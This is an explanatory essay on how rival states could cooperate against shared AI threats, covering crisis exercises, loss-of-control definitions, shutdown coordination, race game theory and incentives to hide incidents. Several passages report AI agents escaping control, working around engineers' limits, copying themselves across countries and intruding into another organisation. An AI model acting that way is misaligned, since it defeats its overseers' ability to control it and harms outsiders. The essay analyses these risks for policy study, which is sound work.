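# Rivalry between states and cooperation on shared AI threats

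## What is a shared AI threat, and what can a state do about it alone or with others?

A shared AI threat is a danger from AI that would harm rival states alike and that none of them can fully remove alone. In a 2025 crisis exercise run by the research organisation RAND, hijacked vehicles, drones and utility systems kill 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world, and the US government cannot tell who is behind them. A week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents under nobody's control. Such agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

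*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's security advisers. If China was behind the attack, the players saw it as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, meaning an AI system acting in the world outside any person's or government's control, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so the choice of response depended on attribution, or working out who or what caused the attack. Four two-hour sessions with only American roles are weak evidence of what a real government would do, but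 these responses would conflict whoever the players were.

### Four kinds of incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through an accident, misuse or its own unauthorised action. Many incidents threaten only one country. Asking who suffers and who can stop the harm helps identify the threats that rivals share.

Suppose an AI developer finds that a model on its own servers keeps working around the limits its engineers set. The accident harms the company first, then perhaps its customers. The company can shut the model down, and its home government can order it to. Foreign governments can do neither, and they depend on somebody telling them about the accident. It becomes their problem if the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, get out of the company, because whoever holds the weights can run the model anywhere.

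Such an accident may be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Experts define the term differently. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes any failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose system, if the consequences could be catastrophic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A model misbehaving in one data centre might meet the first definition but not the second. Two governments using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same event was a loss of control, and so whether there was anything to report.

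An AI agent that leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's systems harms outsiders from the start. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes an intrusion in 2026 that about seven hundred agents from an OpenAI evaluation mounted against another organisation over several days. The victim of such an intrusion can close the security hole the agents came through, but only the developer can shut them down, and only while they run on computers it controls. Once copies run on rented or stolen machines in several countries, nobody can reach all of them, and the incident becomes a fully shared threat.

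Deliberate use is different because somebody wants the harm. When a state directs the agents, its target suffers and the attacking state can call them off, so the two states share no danger unless the attacker loses control of the agents. Criminal use comes closer to a shared threat, since criminals can extort hospitals in any country. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* draws on exercises for European officials in which criminals exploit a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT. At first, governments have some control over the model the criminals use. They lose it when a rival model of equal capability appears with few safety constraints and open weights, so that anyone can download it. Stopping the attacks then falls to the police of whichever country the criminals are in.

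The remaining kind is the failure of a military system, such as a targeting program that picks out a civilian convoy or an autonomous drone that crosses a border. Such a failure harms its victims, and it may also harm the state that operates the system if the other side mistakes the malfunction for a deliberate act. Only the armed force running the system can switch it off, and that force will be reluctant to explain the fault to a rival. Civilian reporting rules do not cover these failures. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence of eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination and applies it to ten cases. Military AI targeting is excluded at the second test because the framework keeps the exemptions that existing regulation gives to armed forces.

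In an interview with the US broadcaster VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution uses a coarser division, between accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. This division is sensible for deciding what to do, but in the first hours a victim sees only the damage, which any of the four kinds could have caused.

### What governments can do together

The easiest joint step is for one government to warn another that something has gone wrong. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for such warnings. Even a warning takes preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

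The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. Under California's law on frontier models, SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable critical incident only when it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act also requires harm in most categories. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer may detect the theft but never see the damage, which happens elsewhere. By the time anyone has confirmed harm, it may be too late for a useful warning. They would escalate immediately when a model's weights leak, its developer loses control of it, or it helps someone toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

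Sharing technical data requires a state to reveal more. To stop an agent, the other side needs to know which software flaw it used, how it copies itself and what it does when someone tries to block it. This information can also show a rival how the model works and where the sender's networks are weak. A government may not hold the information itself. Players in the RAND exercise noted that Washington would depend on network owners for information about the agents' behaviour, and on private laboratories for people able to interpret it.

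In a coordinated shutdown, several governments cut off computers, networks or power at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue agent runs 10,000 copies of itself, half in country A and the rest in B and C, and that the copies double every day. A closes its data centres and removes all 5,000 copies there. If B and C do nothing, their 5,000 copies become 10,000 a day later, and A has to stay disconnected or let them back in. A alone has gone through the disruption of a shutdown, and it has set the agent back by only one day. If all three countries act within the same hour and find every copy, the agent can't spread again.

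Gruetzemacher grades such measures by severity, from isolating a single system, to splitting up national networks, to shutdowns across several countries and, at the extreme, cutting off power supplies. When automated systems interact badly by accident and the problem escalates, disconnecting them ends it, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. A system that works against its operators will adapt to each countermeasure, so people have to plan and authorise a series of increasingly strong ones. The scheme is conceptual, and he reports no trial of it. Still, states do seem to need to agree beforehand on automatic breakers that span borders, since some failures could spread before officials had time to telephone each other.

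Mutual restraint in development is the hardest step. Rivals would agree to slow or limit the building of more capable systems, and they would have to keep that agreement for years, long after the shock that prompted it. The main obstacle is checking that they comply. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often do the same things, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and commercial secrets to confirm its compliance.

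### What a government can do alone

Unilateral action is a step a government takes without the agreement of the other states it affects. The options range from doing nothing visible to using open force.

| Step | What the government hopes to gain | What it does to other states |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Time, secrecy, no embarrassment | Leaves them exposed to a danger they do not know about |
| Isolating its own networks | Fewer routes for the attacker | Reduces attacks from its territory, but cuts off services they use there |
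| Cutting off a rival's access to chips, models or cloud computing | A slower rival and fewer chances of theft | Weakens the rival, possibly including its defences |
| Mobilising forces | Readiness in case a state was responsible | Forces the rival to guess whether an attack is coming |
| Sabotaging a rival's AI project | Delay, with a chance of staying hidden | Causes damage and makes every later accident look suspicious |
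| Open attack | A longer delay | Invites retaliation and perhaps war |

Some of these steps reduce the danger for everyone, while others shift it onto someone else. Players in the RAND exercise looked for "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever or whatever caused the attack. They named stronger cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A country that quarantines its own infected machines also protects its neighbours, including rivals, and it can do so without anyone's permission and before the attack has been attributed.

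A protective measure can become dangerous when carried out on a large scale. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three extreme measures: shutting down the global internet, releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can disable electronics over a wide area. In principle, one state could carry out any of these alone and at short notice. Although the target would be the AI, a pulse or an internet shutdown would also harm countries that had no say in the decision, and a rival that detected the nuclear launch might well mistake it for an attack. Gruetzemacher argues that once a system has entrenched itself globally, a response will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty.

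A government may use sabotage or attack even when no incident has occurred, as preventive action to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. This differs from pre-emption, which aims to forestall an attack the government believes is imminent. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects that responsibility for a large conventional strike would be obvious, while responsibility for cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden. The chance of staying hidden makes these methods tempting and weakens any threat to punish their use.

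### Why nobody can make rivals cooperate

Inside a country, a court can order a company to disclose an accident and the police can enforce the order. No body has that power over the United States and China. Scholars call this lack of a common authority anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from it. A state that keeps its promise while others break theirs has nobody to appeal to. Because every state knows this, all may hold back from a policy that would benefit them all. Anarchy does not rule out cooperation, though. *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (Lipson, 1984) sets out the view that states can build effective joint controls without a common power above them, and that trade is the most favorable area for this because expectations there are fairly stable.

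The security dilemma makes matters worse. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make another less safe and provoke a response, even if neither is aggressive. Jervis contrasted window bars, which protect a householder without alarming law-abiding people, with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid coasts, block trade and isolate colonies, so other states had to take those abilities into account whatever Britain intended.

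Much of AI can be used for attack as well as defence. A government that has just suffered an attack by rogue agents might train a model to find flaws in its own power grid before the next one. The same model could find flaws in a rival's grid. The rival can at best observe the capability and has to guess its purpose. Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe's evidence suggests that defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), also finds "security dilemma" a much more accurate name for AI competition than "arms race".

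The dilemma is also more severe for a state that would suffer more if others took advantage of it. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor on the continent made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and might act too late if it waited for proof, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis attributes the difference in policy to this difference in exposure. Much the same applies to AI incidents. A government with working backups and hardened networks can take a few days to find out who attacked it, while one whose power grid may fail tonight has to act sooner. Jervis adds that when a state is safe because it is stronger than everyone else, its safety also puts it in a position to exploit them.

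Even without fear of an attack, a government may refuse a deal that would leave it better off. It may be concerned about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival, because a partner that gains more may later turn those gains into a military advantage. Grieco (1988) gave the realist version of this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large.

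*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is above zero and measures the strength of the rivalry. In an invented example, sharing data about an AI incident would add 10 points to country A's capability and 14 to country B's. If ψ is 0.5, A's security rises by 3 points (10 − 7), so A accepts the deal. If ψ is 0.8, A's security falls by 1.2 points (10 − 11.2), so A refuses, even though the deal would have raised its capability by 10 points. A gains security from the deal only if ψ is below 10/14, or about 0.71. The formula can show what follows if governments weigh relative capability above absolute safety, but it assumes this preference and so is not evidence that any government has it.

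Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains block cooperation between two states but found that the effect fades quickly when there are more. Suppose the example also includes a country C, which stays outside the deal and gains nothing, and A compares itself with the average of its rivals. That average falls to 7, so even at ψ = 0.8 A values the deal at 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 and accepts. Falling a little behind B matters less when A pulls ahead of C. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

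The dispute between Snidal and Grieco matters less for AI because the contest at the frontier is mainly between two countries, and they agree about the two-country case. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, sees the United States as ahead and China as close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The problem is more serious for some joint steps than for others. A warning alone gives the rival very little capability, while technical data may give it a good deal. In talks on restraining development, the two countries would be bargaining over the gap between them.

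## Why does a common danger not by itself make rivals cooperate?

Two governments could recognise the same danger, care nothing about relative gains, and still fail to act together against it, because the best choice for each depends on what the other does, and neither can be sure what that will be. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps show which beliefs lead to cooperation.

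### One example, three games

Suppose countries A and B are both developing more powerful AI systems, and a system that escaped control would harm both. Each can either hold back, building slowly and testing thoroughly, or race. In this invented example, A scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while B holds back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

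A cannot see B's plans, so it estimates the chance p that B will hold back. On average, holding back is then worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3. If A puts p at 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. B reasons the same way and races too. Neither wanted a race, but each gets 2 when it could have had 4.

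Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or an assurance game: cooperating is the best choice if the other side cooperates and a bad choice if it does not. The score of 3 reflects a belief that winning alone is not worth the extra risk, since a system built in a hurry might escape its makers' control. Reassurance can work because A races only to protect itself against B. Evidence that raised p from 0.6 to 0.7 would change A's choice.

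The 3 rises to 5 if A's leaders come to believe that they could control the system and that being first would let them dominate B. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation to joint racing. Reassuring A that B will hold back would not help, because A would still race to get 5 instead of 4. An agreement would need a penalty for cheating worth more than 1 point, and even then A would have to trust B.

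In the next case, the 5 stays but the score for a joint race falls from 2 to −2, because the leaders now accept that if both race, the result will be a disaster worse than falling behind. Racing is worth 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2, and holding back is at least as good only when p is at most 2/3. The game is now chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A holds back if it fears that B will race, and races if it trusts B to hold back. Each government therefore gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, perhaps through a public promise that its leaders could not withdraw without humiliation. If both make such promises and keep them, both get −2.

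| Game | Both hold back | A races alone | Both race | A holds back alone | Holding back pays A when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | p is at least 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | never |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | −2 | 0 | p is at most 2/3 |

So making the disaster worse did not produce cooperation, because A's leaders still wanted to win alone. Suppose they also gave up that wish, so that racing alone scored 3 again and a joint race scored −2. Racing would then be worth 5p − 2, which is less than the 4p from holding back whatever p is, so A would hold back without needing to trust B. The common danger is enough by itself only in this case.

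A large enough disaster could bring about both changes, because the winner's own system might cause it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how large in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, an estimate based on expert surveys. They measure the harm from that disaster in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

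The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation). Both states race if the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma, where joint pausing and joint racing are both stable. Even if the disaster were five times as bad as victory is good, both would race if neither trusted the other. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

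When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the state behind races to catch up. Both face the same danger, but the state behind has more to gain from cutting corners. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its model reduces years of competition to one decision, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, they suggest there may be a wide range of conditions in which governments see the danger but still need trust to cooperate.

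### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

People who call for a race often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes this remark to dispute the idea behind it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also treats AI development as a game in which defection is always the better choice, and concludes that cooperation would fail even if states faced the choice repeatedly.

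*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence is a mistake even if its supporters' assumptions are right. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, know about this advantage and put their own survival first. The paper argues that states would have no reason to race without these assumptions, but that even if they hold, a state has to get past three dangers to win.

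A state racing to build advanced AI has to avoid a war. A system able to cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent threatens that rival's existence, so the rival has reason to steal the project or attack it before it is finished. The racing state would struggle to keep the project secret, because a project of this size needs data centres that are hard to hide. The rival might hold off if it expects to win the race itself, but that requires a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

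The state also has to keep control of what it builds. To beat every army and every other AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve very quickly, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Methods for controlling a weaker system may not work on a far more capable one, and developers would have little time to invent others. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes a loss of control both more likely and more harmful, though they take no position on how likely it is in general.

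Even a controlled system would be dangerous at home, because whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, could overpower the rest of the country. An American victory might therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect. Together, these dangers make winning alone worth less than joint restraint. In the invented example, the payoff for winning alone falls from 5 back to 3 or lower, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

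Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. Swapping those two figures makes the table fit the trust dilemma they describe in the text. Restraint is then the better choice once the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds only 1/9. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

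The threshold is this low only if holding back alone is just slightly worse than a joint race. Yet Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions imply that a state that holds back alone may end up at its rival's mercy, which they consider as bad as extinction. If the payoff for holding back alone in the invented trust dilemma falls from 0 to −8, the required p rises from 2/3 to 10/11, or about 0.91. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a joint race is nearly as bad, because it too may end in war, defeat or loss of control. The main question is how much better a country's chances are in a race than when it holds back alone.

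The same paper gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States does not build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, with results it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that puts survival first would build the system, even though doing so may destroy humanity. It would hold back if inspections or an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

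The assumption that governments are rational and well informed is the easiest to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose a race, but they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. Governments would then be less likely to launch a preventive strike on a rival's project, but they would also underestimate the danger of rogue AI. A leader who does not believe in that danger is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if an outside expert would model the situation as a different game.

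The two governments may also see the situation differently. Suppose A sees a trust dilemma and B sees a prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it puts the chance that B will hold back at zero and races as well, even though it is right about the danger. Cooperation therefore requires both governments to understand the risk and each to believe that the other does.

Leaders may also understand the risk and accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A government is also not a single person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US administration faces an election every four years, which may favour short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

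Others doubt that AI would give any state a decisive advantage. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. If these doubts are justified, there is less reason to race or to expect the sudden jump in capability that would make control so hard. An AI system could still escape and do great harm without being able to defeat an army, but governments could compete in AI for years without either side believing that the next step might be fatal.

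Other models allow for both games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares strategies under different beliefs about costs and timing, including the returns a state earns along the way. Root (2026) adds shared existential and systemic risks to his model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a good reply to someone who accepts both of its assumptions and still wants to race. It is much weaker as a forecast of what governments will do, because leaders on both sides would have to believe those assumptions.

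### Whose effort counts?

Whether a danger requires cooperation depends on whose effort determines how safe everyone is. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined two kinds of danger. His example of a weakest-link danger was a low island where each citizen builds the dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so everybody is only as safe as the least careful neighbour. His best-shot example was a missile heading for a city defended by several batteries. One hit destroys the missile, so only the best battery matters.

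*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) gives a numerical version of the weakest-link case. Ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each receives twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. If all choose 10, each gets 10. If one player drops to 2, that player gets 2 and the other nine get −6 each. Each player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, since doing more brings no gain, as *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains.

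Any level of effort is stable if all the players choose it. That includes zero, the only choice that can never lead to a loss. The game is a trust dilemma with ten players, and it gets harder with each player added. If a player is 95% sure that each of the other nine will do their part, and their choices are independent, the chance that all nine will is only about 63%.

The theft of model weights is a weakest-link danger. If laboratories in three countries hold equally powerful models, a thief will try the one with the poorest security, so good security in the other two countries won't prevent the theft. A rogue agent that has already spread can likewise survive in whichever country is slowest to remove it from its networks. Reckless development is another example. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a survey that found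 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

One capable state can deal with some other incidents alone, such as a model that misbehaves only on its developer's servers. If agents are spreading through a flaw in common software, a single laboratory may find the flaw and publish a repair, but every country still has to install it. An incident that one state could handle alone can also come to require help from others, as when a rogue agent copies itself onto machines abroad.

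In a weakest-link danger, a strong state can't make itself safe by spending more at home, so it has reason to help the weakest participant, even a rival. The United States did something like this in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, but help with AI safety may reveal more. Bucknall and colleagues note that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which was developed partly as a safety method, also improves the model's performance.

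If one state can remove the danger by itself, acting alone is the right choice, because waiting for an agreement only causes delay. But that state may not act. It may hope that someone else will pay for the work, or it may keep a software flaw secret because its own spies want to use it.

### Common dangers in the laboratory

Game theory can show which outcomes are stable, but not which of them people will reach. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested what people do in practice, using groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

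A fair share was €20 per person. At a 90% risk, members of a group that met the target in equal shares each kept €20, while members of a group that paid nothing kept an average of €4. Even so, only five of ten groups reached the target. At a 50% risk, where paying a fair share to meet the target and paying nothing were worth the same on average, one of ten groups reached it. At 10%, where paying nothing was worth more on average, none did. In the groups that failed at 90%, all six players would have gained from success, but a player who expected the others to fall short had no reason to keep paying.

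Unlike the players just described, those in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) could exchange proposals and nonbinding pledges. Four hundred students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend and another €20 that they could not spend but could lose. They could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed 150 chips.

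Each player finished with €32.50 if everyone gave 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody gave anything. When the players knew that the threshold was 150, groups avoided the disaster 18 times out of 20, and each of the two failures happened because one player gave far less than promised. It made no difference whether the players knew the exact size of the loss or only that it lay between €10 and €20.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain. A spinning wheel picked a number between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. No group avoided the disaster. Sixteen of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. The groups had proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, but they contributed an average of about 78 chips, roughly half of what their members had pledged.

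Cooperation collapsed because uncertainty about the threshold turned a game of coordination into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known and the other nine players give 15 chips each, a player's own 15 chips decide whether the whole group is safe. Those chips cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15. If the threshold is unknown, one extra €1 chip lowers the risk by at most one percentage point. Including the ordinary return of €0.05, the chip is worth at most €0.20 to the player who buys it and €2 to the group. All the players would gain if everyone bought more chips, but each does better by leaving the purchase to others.

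The students in the experiments had equal resources and no history of hostility, and none of them could use the money they saved to dominate the others. Rival states can use their savings that way, so the experiments are probably too optimistic in this respect. But governments can inspect, punish and negotiate for years, which the students could not. Only two states are at the frontier of AI, which also makes it harder to free-ride on others' contributions. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, told the news agency IPS that failed groups might do better if they played again. Governments could learn from small AI incidents, but they might get no second try after a major loss of control.

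Leaders also decide on behalf of other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a version of the game with 630 students, in which some groups elected representatives to play for them. The voters tended to elect selfish players, who gave little. The groups still benefited, because fairer players made up the difference. Two governments that both sent such negotiators would be in a game of chicken, with nobody else to cover the shortfall.

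The threshold result is probably the most useful for AI. Nobody knows how capable a system can become before its makers lose control of it, so a treaty limiting development would resemble the version with the spinning wheel. Governments might announce ambitious limits and then do less than they promised. Containing a rogue agent has a clearer target, since every copy must be removed, although it may be hard to tell when that has happened. On this evidence, rivals should find it easier to agree on containment than on limits to development.

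### Smallpox and masks

Rivals have sometimes worked together for decades against a common danger. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States paid for a large campaign in West and Central Africa, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified worldwide programme that began in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

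Smallpox was a weakest-link danger, because a single infected country could reinfect all the others. Both superpowers therefore had a reason to pay for vaccination in poorer countries. It also helped that everyone knew and feared the disease and that the target was exactly zero cases. A country that vaccinated its own people protected them even if the worldwide effort failed, so cooperating alone was never a disaster. Neither superpower could gain much power over the other by letting the disease survive in Africa or Asia.

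The two states remained rivals even as they cooperated against smallpox, and one of them prepared to use the virus in a war. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later described how the programme had produced smallpox as a weapon while Soviet vaccine was helping to eradicate the disease. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and their populations lost immunity.

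In spring 2020, a common danger led even friendly states to withhold supplies from one another. As COVID-19 spread in early March, Germany banned most exports of masks and other protective equipment and France requisitioned its supplies, while Italy was asking its European partners for help. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic. These governments knew about the danger, but a mask sent abroad was one that their own nurses could not wear, so keeping it looked better whatever other countries did. Because many countries made the same choice, they cut one another off from supplies and parts that all of them needed.

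A serious AI incident could make skilled engineers and uncompromised servers similarly scarce, and a government that lent them to a rival would have fewer for itself. But a government that shares a description of the software flaw still has that description, though sharing it may reveal secrets.

Some of the restrictions of 2020 did not last long. In early April, the US government asked the manufacturer 3M to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company warned that other countries would retaliate and that the United States could end up with fewer respirators than before. Within days, the two sides agreed that the exports would continue. The European Commission pressed member states to lift their bans on exports to each other, and Germany gave up its ban, so masks could again cross from Germany into Italy. But the Commission also began requiring exporters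 to get permission to send masks outside the Union.

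## Why would a government hide an AI incident or report it late?

A government can easily warn another about an AI incident, but the warning may reveal a lot that it would rather keep secret. Suppose a model escapes from a laboratory in country A and breaks into a power company in country B. For the warning to help B, A has to describe what the model did and how it got in.

From that description, B learns how capable A's models are and that A's laboratory could not contain its own model. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, wondered in public whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American developers were debating, according to Mint's *AI race*. If China reported an escaped agent, Washington would also learn the answer.

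A also takes the blame. B may demand compensation, and A's own citizens may ask who allowed the test. B may also use the incident as grounds to ban A's models or cut off its supply of chips. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses "certain forces in Washington" of using AI risks as a pretext for tighter chip export controls. An official in Beijing who believes this will be reluctant to report an incident that could be used to justify such controls.

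In return, A may get help, such as a repair for the flaw or a list of machines the model has reached. Private companies have already cooperated in this way across the US–China divide. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* describes how the Californian security company Calif used AI tools to find a way to take over a WeChat account in seconds. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaw. But Calif had little to lose by reporting a weakness in somebody else's product, whereas a government that reports an escaped model has to admit a problem of its own.

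### When does reporting pay?

A government that keeps quiet takes the risk that others will find out. They may then suspect that it caused the incident on purpose, and they will be slower to believe its next denial. Whether reporting pays depends on four quantities:

- H is the value of the help that a warning brings.
- C is the cost of disclosure: the secrets, the blame and any restrictions that follow.
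- K is the extra penalty if the government hides the incident and is found out, including the damage from secrets that come out anyway.
- d is the chance of being found out.

By reporting, the government gains H and loses C, so reporting is worth H − C. By hiding the incident, it loses nothing if it succeeds and K if it fails. If the probability of failure is d, hiding is worth −dK on average. The government is therefore better off reporting if H + dK is greater than C.

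Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 10, C is 25 and K is 40. Reporting leaves the government 15 points worse off, and hiding leaves it 40d points worse off on average, so it reports only if d is above 15/40, or 0.375. If the chance of discovery is 30%, it hides the incident. Suppose other governments then promise not to impose sanctions on a state that reports promptly, which cuts C to 15. The threshold falls to 5/40, or 0.125, and the same government reports. To lower the threshold as far by punishing concealment, they would have to triple K to 120.

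This calculation leaves out the harm to other countries. Even if a warning from A would save B 100 points, A's choice stays the same unless B can reward or punish A. A government can therefore be acting rationally in its own interest when it hides an incident that every other country urgently needs to know about.

The rule also helps explain why governments report late. A might put d at 0.2 on the first day and at 0.5 on the third, once victims abroad start comparing their records. If C is 25, A stays silent for two days and reports on the third. A government can also have innocent reasons to wait, since early information is often wrong and a false alarm is embarrassing. But if a rogue agent's copies double every day, there will be eight times as many after a three-day delay.

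### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on Sunday afternoon without telling foreign governments or most of their own citizens about the explosion.

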